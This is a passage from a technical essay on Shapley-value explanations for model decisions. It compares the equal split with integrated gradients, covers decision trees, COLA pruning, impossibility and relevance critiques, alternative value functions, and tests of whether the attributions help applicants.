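Both Shapley methods are much better than ordering pixels by how much they change. The paper's headline figure of 3.5 times fewer edits compares Aumann-SHAP with that ordering, not with the equal split. The two Shapley methods differ by one edit on one pair of images, with attributions estimated from 200 random orders, which is too little evidence to show that cutting the changes into steps helps.

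### Is the equal split biased?

Belahcen and Mussard say that the equal split has an "irreducible bias" of 0.167 on x₁x₂², the difference between 1/2 and 1/3. The 1/3 they treat as correct is the integral along the straight line, which is the limit of their own method. The example therefore confirms that their method converges to this integral, but doesn't show that the integral is the right way to divide the interaction.

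The straight line also depends on how someone happened to record the features. Suppose that the data contain z = x₂² instead of x₂. The model is then x₁z + x₃. It makes the same prediction for every case, and z still moves from 0 to 1, but the straight line now divides the interaction equally:

| Recorded feature | Interaction | Straight-line shares | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₁x₂² | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
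| z = x₂² | x₁z | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| w = √x₂ | x₁w⁴ | 1/5 and 4/5 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Integrated gradients do have a weaker invariance, called affine scale invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates it with temperature, where the attributed values must be the same in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. This covers linear changes of units but not squares, roots or logarithms. Models of income commonly use either euros or a logarithmic scale. If a counterfactual raises income from €20,000 to €80,000, the halfway point is €50,000 in euros but €40,000 on a logarithmic scale.

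Sundararajan and Najmi show that integrated gradients and the equal split both satisfy the usual Shapley axioms and affine scale invariance, so distinguishing them requires a further axiom. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, which requires that each feature receive credit in proportion to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1), they give 180 and 36, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of the feature values, while the equal split gives 170 and 46.

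The equal split instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never reduces its credit. Integrated gradients can violate this, for example when the model returns the smaller of two inputs and the reference is (0,0). At (1,3), integrated gradients give all the credit, 1, to the first input. At (4,3), they give all the credit, 3, to the second, so raising the first input from 1 to 4 reduces its credit from 1 to 0. The equal split gives the first input 1/2 at (1,3) and 3/2 at (4,3).

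Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the case of (1,3) and conclude that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". But they raise a practical objection to the equal split because, like the marginal rule, it can give the model unrealistic mixed inputs. On an image, the straight line produces dimmed versions of the picture instead of a patchwork. The straight line's advantage is less clear for tabular data, because the halfway point between two real people may also be impossible. Lu and Borgonovo's method includes a check for impossible points.

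Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that integrated gradients are the only symmetric method based on a single path. However, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes a later finding that other single-path methods satisfy the same axioms. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight path used by integrated gradients with another path, and the resulting values still add up to the change in output.

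### Trees and other models with jumps

The limit theorem requires continuous derivatives, which excludes decision trees. A tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and integrated gradients don't apply. Aumann-SHAP can still compute shares on a finite grid, but the shares may be unstable.

Suppose that a tree adds 1 point once the first feature has covered at least 50% of its move and the second at least 51%. In each ordering of the steps, all the credit goes to the feature that reaches its threshold last. With ten steps per feature, the first reaches its threshold after five steps and the second after six, so the second gets 67% of the credit on average. With 11 steps, both take six and each gets half. As the steps get smaller, the second feature's share approaches 100%. With very small steps, if retraining moved the second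 feature's threshold from 51% to 49%, nearly all the credit would go to the first feature instead. The equal split gives each feature half in all these cases.

The comparison of 138 applicants and the heart-disease example both used boosted trees, so the theorem does not apply to either. Strictly, it also excludes the image classifier, because ReLU units put kinks in its output. This should rarely matter unless the path runs along a kink.

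For most counterfactual explanations of tabular data, the equal split is the better default. It can be computed exactly with 2ᵏ model runs, works for any model and doesn't depend on how the features are coded between their old and new values. Feng and colleagues also recommend it as the more widely applicable rule, after finding only modest differences between it and the straight-line rule on simulated data. The straight-line rule is reasonable when the features really would change gradually and together, on a scale with a clear meaning.

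### Dropping needless changes

Counterfactual generators often change more features than necessary. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* introduces an algorithm called COLA, which uses Shapley values to choose which changes to keep. COLA accepts the output of any generator and can work on a whole group of people at once.

COLA first matches the original inputs with the counterfactual ones by optimal transport, which minimises the total squared distance between matched inputs. This provides a pairing when the generator doesn't supply one. COLA then computes each person's Shapley values with the matched counterfactuals as the reference, and draws a fixed number of changes at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute size of these Shapley values. Features that aren't drawn keep their original values.

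The tests covered four data sets, with four randomly chosen combinations of model and generator for each and 100 runs per combination. The table shows the average number of changes COLA needed, and in brackets the share of the generator's original changes:

| Data set | Features | For 80% of the effect | For the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | 1.70 (24%) | 3.13 (45%) |
| Hotel bookings | 29 | 2.50 (15%) | 4.44 (26%) |
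| COMPAS (reoffending) | 15 | 1.25 (15%) | 2.45 (30%) |
| Home equity credit | 23 | 2.35 (13%) | 7.75 (45%) |

Versions of the algorithm that matched people at random or computed Shapley values against the training data never reached the full effect, so the matching is an important part of the method.

The effect in this table is how far the group's outputs move towards those of the original counterfactuals. A group can reach 80% of the effect without 80% of its people getting the desired decision. With absolute values, a change that pushes the output the wrong way can be as likely to be kept as a helpful one.

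For one person with a few changed features, it is simpler and more reliable to pick the smallest set of changes that is accepted, since the 2ᵏ model runs behind the equal split already include every smaller set. The Shapley values alone may not show which change to drop. In the running example, b and c have equal values, but dropping c loses twice as many points. Shapley values become useful for pruning when there are too many combinations to try, and even then we need one more model run to check that the shortened list still leads to acceptance.

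## Testing what the attributions can support

Suppose we have computed the Shapley values exactly. In the running example, where the score is 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ac, b and c each receive 10 points of credit for the move from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). Yet with a threshold of 50, changing a alone is enough for acceptance, while changing both b and c without a is not.

This mismatch arises partly because these values explain the score rather than the yes/no decision. For the decision, a gets all the credit. But exact values can mislead even when they explain the right output.

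### Two models with the same explanation

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, with attributions that add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background. Linearity extends the additivity axiom to weighted sums of models. They consider questions such as how the output responds to small changes in the input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what would give someone recourse.

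A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. The feature takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and we explain the output for an applicant at 3:

| Model | Output at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | Mean | Shapley value at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

If the lender accepts scores of 25 or more, the applicant has to move up to 4 under model A and down to 2 under model B. The value of 8 is not enough to tell which direction is right. A rule that answers "up" with probability p is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B, so its average accuracy over the two models is one half for any p.

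Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the argument also extends to larger models. The difference between A and B is 0 at the explained input and averages 0 over the background. Under the marginal rule, adding this difference to any model leaves all its Shapley values unchanged but changes its behaviour near the explained input. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, and neural networks easily meet this requirement.

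This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained models behave this way. It also doesn't apply to simple classes such as linear models. In a linear model, the Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, so it reveals the direction of the effect unless the feature is at its mean.

Choosing a reference that matches the question also helps. With 4 as the only reference input, the value is −10 for model A and +10 for model B, so the applicant can see what moving to 4 would do. With several features, the values add up to the effect of moving all of them to the reference, but the effect of moving just one can differ from that feature's value.

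Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to it. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. In the example, running the model at 2 and at 4 answers the question.

### Irrelevant features with high values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that is relevant.

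They call a set of features sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would stop being sufficient if we dropped any member. Equivalently, a relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction.

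*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes/no features. We can picture it as an alarm that sounds when it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors detects something. In the case to be explained, the alarm is switched on but silent because no sensor detects anything. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether or not the alarm is switched on, so they are relevant and the switch is not. Yet with all 16 inputs equally likely, the switch has a Shapley value of 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than each sensor's −0.120.

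The switch's Shapley value comes from coalitions that leave out at least one sensor. The switch being on raises the chance of an alarm by 3/16 when we know nothing about the sensors, by 1/4 when we know that one or two are quiet, and by 0 when we know that all three are. The Shapley value is the average over the four coalition sizes, 0.172.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence of this result based on the signs of the values, because the switch plays no part in producing the silence or in ending it. On that defence, the switch has a positive value because being on makes an alarm more likely, and the sensors have negative values because they are quiet. The explanation is sensible when read this way, but people often rank features by absolute value, which puts the switch first. Marques-Silva and Huang also find cases where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign.

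They checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. The last column of the table gives their percentages, and the middle one follows from their counts:

| Problem | Share of all inputs | Functions with at least one such input |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 74.6% | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 10.0% | 61.7% |
| The same, with both values of the same sign | 1.1% | 11.6% |
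| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The middle column better shows how common each problem is, because the last column counts a function even if only one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. But most of these functions don't resemble a trained model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that examples of an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one exist for every number of features from four up, but this also doesn't establish how often they occur in practice.

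The problem also occurs in models with numerical outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a small regression tree that returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ is 1 and −0.5 if x₂ is 0. For the input (1,1), the output can change only if x₁ changes. Fixing x₁ at 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when x₂ is allowed to vary, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when x₂ is fixed at 1. The two effects cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the objection to models with a limit on how fast their output can change as the inputs change.

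### A different value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva traced the problem to the value function alone. We can therefore keep Shapley's rule and change the value function, giving a coalition the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't.

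This removes the problem by construction. An irrelevant feature always has a value of zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. A relevant feature completes at least one minimal sufficient set, so its value is always positive.

A cheaper change is to keep the averages but apply them to a yes/no output that records whether the prediction stays the same. The three choices give these values:

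| Value of a coalition | Tree: x₁ and x₂ | Alarm: switch | Alarm: each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 and 0.25 | 0.172 | −0.120 |
| Chance of the same prediction | 0.5 and 0 | −0.172 | 0.120 |
| 1 if sufficient, 0 otherwise | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

The change that takes less computation corrects the attributions for the tree, but for the alarm it only reverses their signs. Létoffé and colleagues likewise say their modification of the SHAP software removes some of the known problems and has a negligible effect on running time.

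With this reply, the critics concede that Shapley's rule isn't the problem. But ordinary SHAP values still don't measure relevance, however accurately we compute them. The axioms hold for both value functions, so we can't use them to choose between the two.

The new values also have drawbacks. They add up to 1 instead of the change in the score, so they don't show how many points a feature contributed or in which direction. For a numerical output, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a different prediction. A single exception makes a set insufficient, even if that combination of values never occurs in reality. Sampling can find an exception but cannot prove that none exists. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the new values are at least as hard to compute as the originals, although they identify some families of classifiers for which the computation is tractable.

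### Do the axioms suit explanation?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question the use of the cooperative game itself. They argue that it gives explanations mathematical properties people may not expect, and that the results fall short of what people want from an explanation. They advise against these explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

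In the running example, acquiring feature c adds 20 points if a is already present and nothing otherwise. A reader might mistake c's Shapley value of 10 for the gain from acquiring it. A single number per feature cannot show that the 20 points require both a and c.

Additivity is probably the hardest axiom to justify for explanations. It suits an ensemble of trees, but a lender's final decision is not a sum of smaller decisions. The best defence is that we don't need to assume it, because Peyton Young proved in 1985 that efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition also single out the Shapley value. Monotonicity means that if a change to the model doesn't reduce a feature's marginal contribution to any coalition, the feature's attribution cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee use a similar property, called consistency. Without such a property, an explanation could give income less credit even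 though the model had come to depend on it more.

Albini and colleagues defend the standard properties by arguing that they typically fit human intuitions about feature importance. This is a reasonable argument for using Shapley values to divide a known total, but not for using them to predict the effect of a change, because none of the properties concerns what happens when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

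The values also describe the model, and a model is a poor guide to causes or even correlations in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still receive credit from SHAP and from counterfactual explanations. Suppose a device's reading is a patient's true blood sugar plus a random drift, and a second sensor measures the drift. The best model subtracts the drift from the reading. If the drift averages 0 and is 2 for this patient, its Shapley value is −2 under the marginal rule. This value correctly describes how the model uses the drift, even though the drift is unrelated to the patient's blood sugar.

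### Tests that a user can run

A simple way to test an explanation is to make the change it ranks highest and run the model again. In the running example, acquiring a reverses the decision. In the alarm example, the switch has the largest absolute Shapley value, but turning it off leaves the alarm silent. If the prediction doesn't flip, the Shapley values may still be correct, but they don't justify recommending that change. If it does flip, a smaller change might also have worked.

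Requiring similar explanations for similar people can be a mistake. Suppose a lender turns down anyone who uses between 40% and 60% of their credit limit. An applicant at 49% can get approved most easily by dropping below 40%, and an applicant at 51% by rising above 60%. Telling each of them the easier route means giving opposite advice to two nearly identical applicants.

The next test is to search directly for the smallest change that works. With 50 features and ten alternative values for each, trying every change to a single feature takes 500 model runs, and trying every pair takes another 122,500. The total is about 2.5% of the 5 million runs in the earlier budget example. If the search finds an easier change than the one based on the Shapley values, the applicant should see that change instead.

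Searching every group of three features would take 19.6 million more runs. For larger searches, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods that express the model and its constraints as an optimization problem. An exact solver can prove that no smaller change exists, while a heuristic search may miss one that does. Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for one common class of these problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, but large models remain a challenge.

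Finally, we can repeat the explanation with another reference. For the refused applicant at (0,0,0), b and c count against her when the reference is (1,1,1), but not when it is the nearest accepted input, (1,0,0). The only conclusion that holds for both references is that a counts most against her.

Counterfactual references also resolve the alarm example without a new value function. The switch is on in every input that makes the alarm sound, as it is in the explained input, so it receives exactly 0. Averaging over these three inputs gives each sensor −1/3, which matches the sufficiency values except for the sign. With yes/no features, this works whenever the counterfactuals contain no needless changes, because every feature they change is then relevant.

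Real explanations can fail this test. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, one run attributes a loan refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run on the same model and applicant attributes it to savings, checking account status and credit history. If sampling error or a different background dataset can change every factor on the list, the applicant has no good reason to act on either version.

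### Do the values help people?

An explanation can pass all of these tests of the model's response and still confuse its reader, so researchers measure understanding with simulation tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they either predict the output after a change to the input or choose a change that alters the prediction. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses forward simulation and a counterfactual task in which users try to alter the prediction by changing only one attribute.

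*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to language models. It examines whether feature attributions put into words and the models' own stated reasons help predict what the models do with altered inputs.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gives SHAP values to a language model that plays a reader with a limited background in machine learning. The model must say whether a proposed change would raise the prediction by more than 5%, lower it by more than 5%, or leave it roughly the same. In the running example, such a reader could easily see c's value of −10 and wrongly conclude that acquiring c alone would raise the refused applicant's score. The paper describes written summaries of such explanations as trust heuristics rather than decision aids, but results from a simulated reader are weak evidence about real readers.

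How people judge the effort involved also matters when they want to change a decision. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 online workers and a two-day study in which 41 participants faced realistic credit applications. The paper argues that the usual measures of a good counterfactual, such as its closeness to the original input, can overlook what people prefer, and it supports taking into account how burdensome each person finds each change. The study did not test SHAP, but it gives reason to doubt that the smallest change is always the best one for the applicant.

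None of this measures how much SHAP values improve people's success at predicting or reversing decisions. A direct test would give the same cases to people who see SHAP values, people who see a plain counterfactual and people who see no explanation, then compare their success rates. If each person attempts one task, reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 390 people per group. With 20 per group, the test would reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 90% or more.
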